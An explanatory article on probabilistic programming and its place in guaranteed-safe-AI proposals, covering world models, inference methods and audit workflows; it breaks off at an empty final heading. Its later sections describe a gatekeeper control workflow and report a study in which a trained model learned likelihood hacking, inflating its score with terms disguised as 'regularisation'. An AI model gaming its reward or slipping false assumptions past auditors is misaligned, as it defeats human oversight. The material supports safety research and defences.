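# Vikash Mansinghka's probabilistic programming and the guaranteed-safe-AI proposals

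## What guaranteed safe AI proposes, and where Mansinghka's work enters

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety that give an AI system a quantitative guarantee, usually a limit on the probability of harm, together with a mathematical argument that the limit holds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced and defined the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They were mainly concerned with AI systems that have a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence, and with systems in safety-critical settings. Every approach needs a mathematical description of the world in which the AI acts, and probabilistic programming is one of the main candidates for writing that description.

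Vikash Mansinghka has spent his career building languages of this kind. He is a principal research scientist at MIT, where he leads the Probabilistic Computing Project. According to MIT's profile page, *Vikash Mansinghka*, the project works probability and randomness into the basic building blocks of software and hardware. The group's systems include Gen, a general-purpose probabilistic programming language, and PClean, which finds and repairs errors in databases.

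### World model, specification, verifier

The definition of guaranteed safe AI has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions may affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of harm. A verifier is a procedure that establishes or bounds how far the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

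*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis behind a research programme of the same name at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes an AI controller that balances an electricity grid as one early use. The world model would describe demand, weather, equipment failures and how the grid responds to the controller's commands. Dalrymple offers a general template for the specification. It compares two runs of the world model, one with the AI controller and one with a controller that does nothing. Both runs use the same ω, which is one complete way of settling everything unknown, such as which lines fail and how cold the night gets. A harm is recorded if somebody is harmed in the first run but not in the second. People also come to harm on grids that no AI controls, so this comparison counts only harm that the AI controller adds. The specification requires the probability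 of a recorded harm, over all possible ω, to stay below 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand.

Dalrymple finds the two common kinds of test too weak to check such a limit. In an evaluation, the developer gives the AI model a finite set of prompts, samples its answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. A bad result proves that a problem exists, but a clean result gives very little information about prompts outside the set. Users can also embed the model in larger programs that call it repeatedly, creating situations that no evaluator tried. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. They are inventive but slow, and they cannot try everything.

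If a developer tests a system in 3,000 randomly drawn situations and sees no failure, standard statistics support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests, and a deployed system meets users and events that this sampling didn't cover.

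Dalrymple instead wants a statement that, for every initial condition C in an infinite family I of plausible conditions, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p. No finite number of trials can settle a claim about infinitely many conditions unless something connects the untried conditions to the tried ones. The world model is meant to provide that connection. If it describes how the grid behaves in general, a proof can cover all of I at once, just as a proof about all triangles covers those nobody has drawn.

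The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model leaves out some route to harm, that harm can still happen even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple's response is to have teams of people audit the models. This requires a modelling language that people can read and that formal methods (mathematical reasoning that a computer can check) can work with.

### What a probabilistic program is

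A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over possible situations and data. Sam Staton, a computer scientist at Oxford, describes probabilistic programming as "writing statistical models by writing programs" (*Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, 2025). For example, a program might first decide at random whether a sensor is broken, with a probability of 1 in 100, and then produce a reading, which is wildly wrong half the time if the sensor is broken and one time in 1,000 if it works. Running the program forwards simulates sensors and readings, but it is more useful to work backwards from observed data to the probabilities of the unobserved choices, which is called inference. The probability that the sensor is broken and gives a wildly wrong reading is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the probability that it works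 and gives one is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. Given a wildly wrong reading, the probability that the sensor is broken is therefore 0.005 / 0.00599, or about 83%. Probabilistic programming systems keep the model separate from the inference procedure, so a modeller can change the program's assumptions about sensors without redoing the mathematics by hand.

Probabilistic programming is attractive for guaranteed safe AI because a model's assumptions are lines of code that an expert can read and dispute ("why 1 in 100?"). It also lets users run the same code twice with the same random choices, as the harm template requires.

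### The documented link

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, and Mansinghka is not one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues thank him in the acknowledgements for contributions and feedback, which does not imply that he agrees with the paper's conclusions.

Mansinghka has closer professional ties to the paper's authors than the acknowledgement suggests. He has published with three of the 17: the MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Tan Zhi-Xuan. He and Tenenbaum also teach together. In August 2024, a few months after the paper came out, both lectured in the same two-day block of a summer course on minds and machines.

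The paper's reference list contains ten works that Mansinghka co-wrote. Two present general-purpose languages, Church and Gen. Two more present 3DP3 and Bayes3D, systems that infer three-dimensional scenes from images. Three cover underlying methods. ADEV works out how a program's average result changes as its settings change. SMCP3 extends sequential Monte Carlo, an inference method that keeps many weighted guesses and reweights, resamples and revises them as data arrive. Matheos and colleagues (2020) automate inference for models in which even the number of objects is unknown. Saad and colleagues (2023) learn the structure of time series from data. The remaining two, Lew and colleagues (2020) and Wong and colleagues (2023), combine probabilistic programs with language models.

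Dalrymple and colleagues draw on this work for three ways of getting a world model: people write it by hand, language models write it, or an algorithm learns it from data. The evidence behind the citations is uneven. For world models written by language models, one of the works they cite is Lew and colleagues (2020), *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*. In that study, the researchers used language models to supply common-sense knowledge within a probabilistic program, which structured the reasoning. The language models did not write the program. On two open-ended reasoning tasks, the combination matched the spread of human answers more closely than the language models did alone. This is useful evidence for dividing the work this way, but it does not show that a language model can write a correct model of a power grid. The work by Wong and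 colleagues is more relevant because it studies how to translate ordinary language into probabilistic programs.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI does not specify a modelling language. A world model could be a set of differential equations and contain no probabilistic program. Mansinghka's work offers one way to build the world model, which is one of the definition's three components.

There is less written evidence of Mansinghka's work in the ARIA programme. Two of the 63 references in the revised text of *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) are papers that Mansinghka co-wrote. Dalrymple cites both under the heading "World-modelling ML", in a list of seven suggested jobs for AI systems that assist human modellers. PClean is the example for proposing corrections that make data consistent and plausible, and Wong and colleagues' paper is the example for using data to set up and fill in a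 combination of probabilistic models. The latter is the only paper of Mansinghka's that both the thesis and the 2024 paper cite. For Bayesian updating on measurements over time, also a specialty of Mansinghka's group, Dalrymple cites other researchers' neural-network methods.

Probabilistic programs also have a small place in the thesis's plan for a modelling language. Dalrymple wants a language that generalises many existing ones, and an appendix sorts the initial candidates into five families: differential equations, Markov processes (systems whose next state depends only on the present one), hybrid systems, Petri nets and probabilistic models. Programs in a probabilistic programming language are one entry in the last family, alongside graphical models, probabilistic logic programs and the models behind image generators. The entry describes large language models as probabilistic programs,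 which is formally correct, since a language model chooses each next word at random from a computed distribution. But nobody can read a language model's assumptions off its billions of weights, so whatever makes a probabilistic program auditable must come from the way people write it rather than from its being a probabilistic program.

Dalrymple also considers it essential to represent Knightian uncertainty, which ordinary probabilistic programs have no way to do. These programs assign a probability to every choice, but for some unknowns, such as what a hostile actor will do, there may be no defensible number. One can represent this uncertainty with a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. Researchers at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, noted that the known mathematics for combining Knightian uncertainty with ordinary probability is awkward for probabilistic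 programming, because the order of two unrelated steps can affect the result. They left open the question of how to fix this.

In another respect, the revision moved the thesis towards Mansinghka's field. The earlier text called for sound bounds, limits that the true probability provably does not exceed, given the world model. The revised text also allows estimates that are only guaranteed to approach the right answer as computation increases, provided that the work includes adversarial training. Sequential Monte Carlo and related methods naturally produce such estimates. Dalrymple does not connect the change with Mansinghka.

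### Mansinghka's own case for probabilistic programs

Mansinghka's public argument is mostly about perception and learning. He gave a long version of it to summer-course students in August 2024 (Mansinghka 2024, *Embodied Cognition*), beginning with a video of a car's perception system facing a horse-drawn buggy. The system's display kept changing what it showed in front of the car, and he remarked that we might describe a person whose perceptions fluctuated like this as delirious. He then discussed Starsky Robotics and Argo AI, two autonomous-driving companies that had closed. By his account, their post-mortems describe systems that improved with more data, though it was hard to predict how quickly or how far they would improve. He contrasted these systems with young children and orangutans, who can see well enough to drive golf carts, and larval zebrafish, which hunt prey in three dimensions.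 He concluded that animals have stable internal models of the world and that training neural networks end to end may be a very expensive way to get such models, if it gets them at all.

His alternative is to build the model in parts. A representation of a lecture hall should contain objects with surfaces, so that a system can simulate moving one chair without adjusting the weights of a large, entangled network. He demonstrated the benefit with a simulated robot that his team had deliberately given the wrong room as its location. When the robot drove into the corridor, its sensor readings stopped matching its map. The program first assigned increasing probability to the sensors being unreliable. It then settled on the simpler explanation that the robot had been in a different room from the start, and corrected its estimate of the robot's position.

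This demonstration is close to what an auditor would want, because one can watch the program's confidence fall and see which assumption it drops. But the program could infer that the robot's sensors were unreliable only because somebody had written a variable for sensor reliability into it. A kind of failure that nobody had included would show up as a poor fit to the data, without a correct diagnosis. The driving examples are also from 2024 or earlier and concern vision, so we can learn little from them about AI agents that work mainly with text and code.

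ProbComp makes a broader claim in an unsigned statement, *Probabilistic Computation Project*. It says that probabilistic programs, unlike neural networks, "can report what they know, what they don't, and why", that engineers can design, debug and test them in modules, and that they can learn new symbolic code from sparse data. It also says they need about a twentieth of the code of expert handwritten implementations and run at least as fast. Mansinghka also stressed brevity in a 2016 interview with Gradient Flow, *Introducing model-based thinking into AI systems*, where he said that about 50 lines in an earlier language, Picture, were enough to recover a 3D model of a face from a single image. He added a qualification that still seems important, which is that inference is not automatic on hard problems and the user has to give the machine hints about how to search. Short programs are easier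 to audit, but an auditor who relies on their answers has to examine those hints too.

A brief search found no statement by Mansinghka for or against guaranteed safe AI. ProbComp presents its work as an alternative route to artificial general intelligence that would be cheaper and more controllable than large neural models. The probabilistic program would be the AI, or at least the part of it that perceives and reasons. Dalrymple would instead use the program as a world model, separate from the system that acts, which may well be a neural network. The verifier would check what that system does against the world model.

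## How a probabilistic program models the world and learns from data

Suppose a delivery robot has to decide whether to enter a corridor. Before any measurement, the probability that someone is there is 0.1. A motion sensor fires with probability 0.9 if someone is there and 0.05 if nobody is. In the pseudocode below, `flip(p)` returns true with probability p.

```
person = flip(0.1)          # is someone in the corridor?
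if person:
    fires = flip(0.9)
else:
    fires = flip(0.05)      # false alarm
observe(fires == false)     # the sensor stayed silent
return person
```

The lines above `observe` are the model, and the `observe` line brings in the data. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a person after a silent reading:

P(person | silent) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 0.012

If the program ran 1,000 times, the sensor would stay silent in about 865 runs, and a person would be there in about ten of those. If the sensor had fired, the chance would have risen to about 0.67. Statisticians call the starting figure of 0.1 the prior and the updated figure of 0.012 for a silent sensor the posterior. Bayesian inference means using this rule to get from the prior to the posterior.

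What the robot should do depends on both the posterior and the risk its operator will tolerate. If the operator tolerates a 1% chance of meeting someone, 0.012 is slightly too high and the robot has to wait. A second silent reading would lower the chance to about 0.0012, but only if the two readings go wrong independently. Dust on the sensor would silence both. If we add a line to the program giving the sensor a 2% chance of being blocked, in which case it never fires, the chance of a person after two silent readings is about 0.0036, three times as high. Both versions use the same rule of inference, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about dust.

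### Why exact inference fails in large models

The denominator of Bayes' rule adds up the probabilities of every way the data could have come about. One corridor has two cases, occupied and empty, but a building with 40 corridors has 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. If people walk between corridors, the program can't treat each one separately. Continuous unknowns, such as positions and speeds, turn the sums into integrals that usually have no closed-form solution.

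*Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Running the game forwards is easy, but working back from a board to the one before it by brute force means checking 2^(N×N) candidates for a board N cells wide. For the 1,024 by 1,024 board in the paper's demonstration, that number has more than 315,000 digits.

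The simplest way to infer an unknown from data is to guess and check. Staton illustrates this with an opinion poll in which 51 of 100 voters favour a candidate. His program draws the candidate's true share of the vote at random, simulates 100 voters and reports whether the candidate wins. One runs it millions of times and keeps only the runs that reproduce the poll. The candidate wins in 58% of those runs, which is the estimated chance of winning. This works because the program has only one important unknown. Even so, it discards about 100 runs in 101, because every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely in advance.

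A common refinement keeps every run and weights it by how well it explains the data. But a run is still unlikely to get a high weight unless all its unknowns have sensible values. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), by van de Meent, Paige, Yang and Wood, points out that good guesses become exponentially rarer as the number of random choices grows. With 20 choices and an even chance of getting each one right, about one run in a million gets them all right.

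### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo builds its guesses step by step as it takes in the data, and drops poor ones along the way. Suppose the robot now watches the corridor second by second. If the corridor is empty, someone walks in with probability 0.01 each second. To keep the arithmetic short, assume nobody leaves. The method keeps 1,000 guesses, called particles.

1. Propose. The system runs the first line of the program 1,000 times. About 100 particles contain a person and 900 don't.
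2. Weight. The sensor is silent. Each particle gets a weight equal to the probability of silence under that guess, which is 0.1 with a person and 0.95 without. The particles with a person hold about 10 of the 865 units of weight, or 0.012, as in the exact calculation.
3. Resample. The system draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones, favouring those with high weights, and then makes the weights equal again. About 12 particles now contain a person. Unlikely guesses mostly disappear and likely ones multiply.
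4. Revise. The system tries random changes to each particle and accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the posterior as it was. With a single yes-or-no unknown there is hardly anything to revise. If each particle is a whole map of a building, this step can repair early mistakes and restore variety among the copies.

In the next second, about ten of the 988 empty particles gain a person, bringing the number of particles with a person to 22. If the sensor now fires, each particle with a person gets a weight of 0.9 and each empty one gets 0.05. The estimated chance that a person is present rises to about 0.29, compared with the exact figure of 0.28.

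Under mild conditions, the estimates approach the true posterior as the number of particles grows. With a fixed number they are approximate, and they can be very poor for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in 10,000, a set of 1,000 independent guesses will miss it about nine times out of ten, and the estimate will then be zero. A modeller who cares about the event can propose it more often and correct for this in the weights. In their tutorial *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) treat the user's two main design choices as how to propose guesses and which series of easier, intermediate problems to use in leading up to the full one.

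### What Gen adds

Earlier systems often offered users a fixed set of inference methods. *Gen* (Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues, 2018) introduced a language with separate constructs for writing models and customising inference. Marco Cusumano-Towner created Gen at Mansinghka's MIT Probabilistic Computing Project, which says the team that maintains it includes Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

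The separation depends on a record called a trace, which lists every random choice in a run by name. In the corridor program, a trace might read "person: false, fires: false". The system can produce a new trace, compute the probability of a given one, or change some of its entries and compute how the probability changes. A user can build an inference method from these operations, apply it to any model that supports them, and change the method without changing the model's assumptions.

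Becker and colleagues show why this matters with a curve-fitting exercise in GenJAX, a newer relative of Gen that runs on graphics processors. Their first model assumed that every data point lay close to a smooth curve. When some points were outliers, inference worked properly but produced a confident, wrong curve, because the model didn't allow for them. Their second model gave each point a 10% chance of being an outlier. It was a better model but had many more unknowns, and weighted guessing failed to find good curves even with 100,000 particles. They kept this model and got good curves with a new inference method, which alternates between deciding which points are outliers and adjusting the curve to fit the others.

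So a bad answer can come from a false assumption or from a search that missed the good explanations.

### Three earlier uses

*PClean* (Lew, Agrawal et al., 2020) applies these ideas to tables full of typos, gaps and duplicates. The user writes a program, typically under 50 lines long, that describes the clean database behind the table and how errors get into it. PClean adds one row at a time by sequential Monte Carlo, then revises its earlier guesses. The revisions let it remove a doctor or hospital that it mistakenly added to explain a row. PClean uses the data in each row when proposing values, which most general-purpose systems of the time did not do, and it enumerates the possible values exactly within small subproblems.

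PClean's largest trial used 2.2 million Medicare records of American clinicians. The misspelling "Abington, MD" appears 152 times in them and the correct "Abingdon, MD" only 42 times, so a majority vote would choose the misspelling. PClean chose the correct spelling because all 152 cases shared a single practice address and the program assumed that a practice repeats its own spelling mistakes. The run took 7 hours and 36 minutes on a laptop. PClean changed 8,245 values, and when the researchers checked the changes by hand, 96.5% were correct. It also filled in 1,535,415 missing cells, and the researchers found 90 correct in a random sample of 100. At that rate, about 150,000 of the filled cells would be wrong.

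On three smaller benchmarks with known answers, PClean scored 0.90, 0.91 and 0.69 on F₁, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of repairs that are right with the share of errors the system finds. The best competing scores were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.51, the first from a system with handwritten Java rules. Lew and colleagues left it to future user studies to test how well people with different levels of expertise can use PClean. They also didn't test what happens when a machine acts on the repaired data, so their results are not evidence about safety.

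A PClean user has to supply the structure of the model. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, written in Gen, that finds the structure automatically for series such as monthly sales figures. It searches over short symbolic expressions built from parts such as a linear trend and a repeating cycle, which can be added, multiplied or switched from one to another at some date. "Linear + Periodic", for instance, means a trend with a seasonal pattern on top. Each particle is a whole expression with its numerical settings. As data arrive, the method reweights and resamples the particles, then revises their expressions by replacing a part or by embedding the old expression in a larger one. Embedding is useful because it keeps the trend a particle has already learned while the method tries adding a cycle.

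On eight datasets, the method reached a given accuracy up to 10 to 100 times faster than earlier ways of searching the same family of models. A simpler search that always takes the best next step was as accurate on three of the datasets and less accurate on five. Saad and colleagues then forecast 1,428 monthly economic series up to 18 months ahead. Their point forecasts beat those of nine statistical and neural methods by more than 14%, and their forecast ranges beat the other methods' by more than 6%. The method took an average of 35 seconds per series. For every method, they reported the lowest error over ten random restarts. This treats the methods alike but makes all of them look more accurate than they would be in practice, since a forecaster can't know in advance which restart will do best.

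This is good evidence that a computer can learn a readable model from data when the family of possible models is well chosen, but the setting was narrow. Each series was a single variable with no outside influences. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of observations, so Saad and colleagues expected to need approximations beyond about 10,000 observations. They didn't test models of what happens when somebody intervenes, as a robot or a grid controller does all the time, or safety in an open-ended setting.

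*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) starts from language instead of data. A large language model translates each sentence into a line of a probabilistic program, and ordinary Bayesian inference does the reasoning. The three basic kinds of line are definitions of how a situation works, observations, and questions. In the corridor example, "the sensor didn't go off" would become the `observe` line, and "the night shift has gone home" might lower the 0.1. Wong and colleagues illustrated the method in four areas: uncertain events such as tug-of-war matches, family relations, physical scenes such as objects on a kitchen table, and the plans of other people. They also had language models write new concepts and whole new models from descriptions.

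Wong and colleagues call their paper "prospective" and describe its examples as minimal ones for teaching. The examples show that the translation can work, but not how often it fails, and they don't test safety in open-ended settings. A wrong translation is worrying because the inference that follows would still be coherent. If "rarely" becomes 0.1 when the speaker meant 0.001, nothing later in the calculation will reveal the error.

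### Where the methods stand now

Probabilistic programs have become much faster. GenJAX runs many particles at once on a graphics processor. On a simple coin-flipping problem it took 0.106 milliseconds, compared with 0.105 milliseconds for code that Becker and colleagues wrote by hand. On the Game of Life board, their program took about 2.8 seconds for 500 rounds of revision. When they ran the recovered board forwards one step, about 93% of the cells matched the target. That is impressive for a problem too large to search exhaustively, but about 70,000 cells were still wrong.

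In their robot experiment, which is closer to the corridor example, a simulated robot with a known map had to work out its position from eight noisy distance readings at each step. Two standard versions of sequential Monte Carlo, each with 200 particles, took 51 and 135 milliseconds. A third version first scored a grid of candidate positions against the readings and proposed new positions near the best one. With only five particles, it took 2.4 milliseconds and was more accurate than the other two. Better proposals helped far more than extra particles, but a person had to design the method for making them.

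In exchange for its speed, GenJAX requires the length of every loop to be fixed before the program runs. This makes it awkward to model a world in which any number of people may walk into a building. *A Design Proposal for GraPPL* (2026), a workshop proposal, criticises languages of this type for hiding memory and parallel threads from the programmer, which restricts custom optimisation.

*Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming* (Loula Guimarães de Campos, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Mansinghka co-advised, describes models of data tables that handle hundreds of millions of rows on graphics processors. PClean's largest trial had 2.2 million rows. The two do different jobs, so this isn't a hundredfold improvement on one task, but the number of rows is no longer the obvious obstacle to scaling.

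Much of the group's recent work uses sequential Monte Carlo to control language models. Staton reproduces an example from 2023 in which a language model has to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. If a filter only blocks each illegal step, the model can write "mortg", which is still legal, and then have no good way to continue. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several drafts going and drops those heading for a dead end.

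In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) applied this to writing Python code, writing database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. The weights could include computationally heavy checks, such as running unfinished code on a test case. Small open models steered this way outperformed models more than eight times their size. The method also beat approaches that check only finished drafts, while using five to ten times fewer particles. This should help a language model write a valid probabilistic program. Testing whether the program describes the world correctly is harder, because there are no test cases for accidents that haven't happened yet.

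In *Self-Steering Language Models*, Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the inference program too. GPT-4o read the task and wrote a program that controlled how a much smaller model extended and scored its drafts. If the program crashed, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again. On writing tasks with strict constraints, such as putting given words in given positions, the small model matched and sometimes beat GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. The researchers wrote one example program by hand for each type of task and withheld the example for the type they were testing. These are 2024 models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current ones would rank. GPT-4o also wrote the final check on the output, and if it misunderstood the task, the check could easily contain the same mistake.

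Those programs describe how to search for a piece of text. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) is closer to world modelling. Its system uses a language model to turn a written description of a situation into a small probabilistic program in stages. The language model first drafts the observations and questions as code, later fills in the background and definitions they rely on, and scores the partial results along the way. Bayesian inference on the finished program then answers the questions. The system builds a new model for each task, so each model would need to be read and checked from scratch.

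Programs can also be learned directly from data. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) describes a search that first lists possible program structures and then changes them at random, guided by how probable each program makes the data. The search lowers a program's score in proportion to the chance that it would run forever, which is a risk when a program can keep generating new branches of itself. A high score means the program accounts well for the data so far, but two programs with equal scores can give very different probabilities to an event that isn't in the data.

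## How a world model is audited and used to bound risk

After one silent reading, the corridor program gives a probability of about 0.0116 that someone is there. Suppose entering an occupied corridor causes a collision with probability 0.2, and the operator now limits the probability of a collision, rather than an encounter, to 0.005 per entry. The collision risk is 0.0116 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0023, which is below the limit, so the robot may enter.

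This small argument has all three parts of guaranteed safe AI. The program is the world model, the limit of 0.005 is the safety specification, and the arithmetic serves as the verifier. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the result's reliability depends on the program's assumptions.

### What auditors look for

Dalrymple wants the audited world model to serve as the "root of trust" for certification. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overstate the danger. An auditor must therefore look for missing lines as well as wrong numbers. The auditor must also determine where the assumptions hold, since a prior of 0.1 may be right for an office at night and far too low at lunchtime.

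Staton gives an example of readable code in Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes. A simulated car draws a threshold distance at random between 4 and 7. If a pedestrian comes closer than that, the car brakes with a strength of about 0.8, and otherwise keeps a steady throttle. A traffic engineer with little programming experience could object that the program leaves out drivers who don't see the pedestrian, as sometimes happens on real roads.

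No audit can establish that a model is exactly right, so the guarantee has to account for the remaining doubt. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for this. Suppose a policy provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000, this bound is about 0.90, so even a perfect proof would leave up to a 10% chance of failure. Reducing that chance to one in 10,000 would require an ε of about one in ten million. The proof doesn't establish that ε is this small, and it is hard to see how an audit could do so for anything that involves people.

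### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made. |
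| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the basic laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

A probabilistic program's level depends on who writes it and who checks it. Dalrymple and colleagues place programs written by language models at level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They expect these programs to be readable by default if the language models learned from human code, and see predictive accuracy as the main difficulty. They place models learned from data at level 2, or at 4 if the models pass further checks. One way to keep learned models readable is to favour those that a computer can translate into ordinary language and back with little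 loss.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" puts handwritten models at level 4 or 5, which seems to conflict with its own definitions. A person could write the corridor program in five minutes, but nobody has derived its false-alarm rate from physics, so it would fit level 3 once experts had audited it. Most handwritten models of power grids or epidemics would probably belong there too, since their makers estimate many of the numbers from data.

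One system can use different levels for different models. For example, engineers might hold a model of the robot's sensors to a much higher standard than a model of how office workers move around.

### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple's 2024 plan makes the audit a routine procedure in which AI systems do most of the writing and searching. He calls the workflow a gatekeeper because an AI system can be deployed only after passing it.

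An AI model reads the robot's maintenance records and finds that something blocks the sensor about 2% of the time. It proposes a patch (a small edit to the world model) that adds this possibility. Other copies of the same frontier model, each fine-tuned for its own job, propose patches after reading scientific papers or talking with experts. Another copy discusses risks and benefits with stakeholder groups and proposes changes to the specification, such as a limit stricter than 0.005.

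Every patch goes into a version control system, which records who changed what, and people review it the way programmers review each other's code. If they accept the sensor patch, the collision risk after one silent reading rises from 0.0023 to 0.0027. The robot still passes, but it needs a new proof because the old one was about the old model.

A separate AI system then searches for that proof and produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 gives the right product. The checker can be small enough for people to verify, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough. If the checker accepts the certificate, the controller can go into use. Otherwise, the software returns an error message or a counterexample, and developers can use counterexamples to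 train the controller further.

Dalrymple would limit the AI systems that write the world model to roughly human ability, but he would allow the proof search and the controller to be far more capable. This difference makes sense because the checker would reject a false proof even from a very capable, dishonest system, but no checker would catch a false assumption in the world model. Such a system could write one that looks reasonable to every reviewer.

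After deployment, software would compare incoming data with the world model, especially with the claims the proof relies on, and raise an alarm if the data stopped matching. In one design that Dalrymple cites, a fast verifier must confirm before each action that a backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

Nora Ammann, now the director of ARIA's programme, wrote in the second version of its thesis (2026) that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning area, which was to train the AI modellers and proof-searchers, and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. Its first applications are now in cybersecurity. Ammann's plan keeps the small trusted checker and the human audit. She argues that as proof search scales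 up, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully.

### How an AI modeller can cheat

Human reviewers have a harder job if developers train the AI modeller to get high scores. The usual score for a probabilistic program is its marginal likelihood, the probability the program assigns to the data. The corridor program assigns 0.865 to silence and 0.135 to an alarm. These add up to 1, and a program that keeps the total at 1 can raise one only by lowering the other.

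Many probabilistic languages also have a command that multiplies the weight of a run by any number. If someone adds a line that multiplies the weight of every run with an empty corridor by 10, the two scores become 8.56 and 0.54, which add up to 9.1. The program now scores better whatever the sensor does. The apparent collision risk after a silent reading falls to 0.00023, a tenth of its value without the added line.

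Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, found that a language model can learn this trick by itself. They count a program as likelihood hacking if its scores, summed or integrated over all possible data, do not total 1. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write programs in PyMC, a probabilistic language built on Python. Each prompt included three simulated coin flips, and the reward was the logarithm of the program's marginal likelihood, estimated by sequential Monte Carlo with 500 particles. Three coin flips have only eight possible outcomes, so the researchers could check a program by adding up its scores for all eight.

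Two training runs lasted 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs per step, and between five and ten programs were checked every five steps. By step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run had failed the test. The highest failure rate in any single check was 12.5% in one run and 20% in the other. The logarithm of a probability can't be above zero, yet 64 of 17,522 working programs in the first run and 42 of 17,042 in the second earned positive rewards. One program added a constant that multiplied every score by about 10,000. Several gave the extra term a name such as "regularisation", which normally means a technique to stop a model from fitting noise, so a hurried reviewer might well approve it.

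These numbers show that the exploit is easy to find, but they are weaker evidence of how far it would spread. Fewer than 0.4% of working programs earned an impossible reward, and the runs were short. The command behind most of the exploits appeared in 4.6% and 3.6% of working programs, while under 1% of programs from seven untrained models contained any exploit. But Qwen3-4B was not one of the seven, and the researchers had told the model in its instructions that it could use the command.

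Their remedy is a restricted language with three rules:

- The program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it. After that, it can treat the value as an ordinary variable.
- The program can't add arbitrary terms to its score.
- The program can't add two distributions together without weighting them so that the total stays at 1.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that no program in this language can hack its likelihood. Each observation contributes one proper distribution to the score, and nothing else can change the score, so summing over the possible values of each data point in turn always gives 1. This also makes the score a sound target for training, because a program's expected score can rise only if its distribution moves closer to the true one.

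The researchers built two practical checkers on these rules. SafePyMC, which inspects PyMC models before inference, rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the one program without an exploit. The researchers had chosen the 20 from the highest-scoring programs. SafePyMC isn't guaranteed to catch every exploit, because Python lets a program alter itself as it runs. SafeStan applies stricter rules to Stan, a more restrictive language. In nine further runs, 11 of 961 sampled programs failed the eight-outcome test without a checker in the training loop, and none of 638 failed with one. Only 218 of those 638 came from runs with a SafeStan-based check; the rest came from runs with a language model as judge. The SafeStan result is encouraging, but 218 programs is a small sample for such a rare failure.

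The rules also exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 Stan models from the web, 62% fit SafeStan either unchanged or after mechanical changes, and the researchers project that two simple improvements would raise this to 79.5%. They note that a model can legitimately observe a variable more than once when one inference runs inside another, as languages such as Gen allow. Mansinghka's group would therefore have to give up some of Gen's flexibility to get this guarantee.

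A program that obeys all three rules can still be badly wrong. The corridor program passes with a prior of 0.1 and would also pass with 0.0001, with or without the line about a blocked sensor. Human auditors still have to decide whether the numbers are right, whether two readings can fail together, and whether the model omits a route to harm. They also need to watch for numerical errors and failures of approximate inference, which the proof doesn't cover. The restriction does save them from hunting for hidden score bonuses, which leaves more time to check whether the model matches the world.

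### From an estimate to a bound

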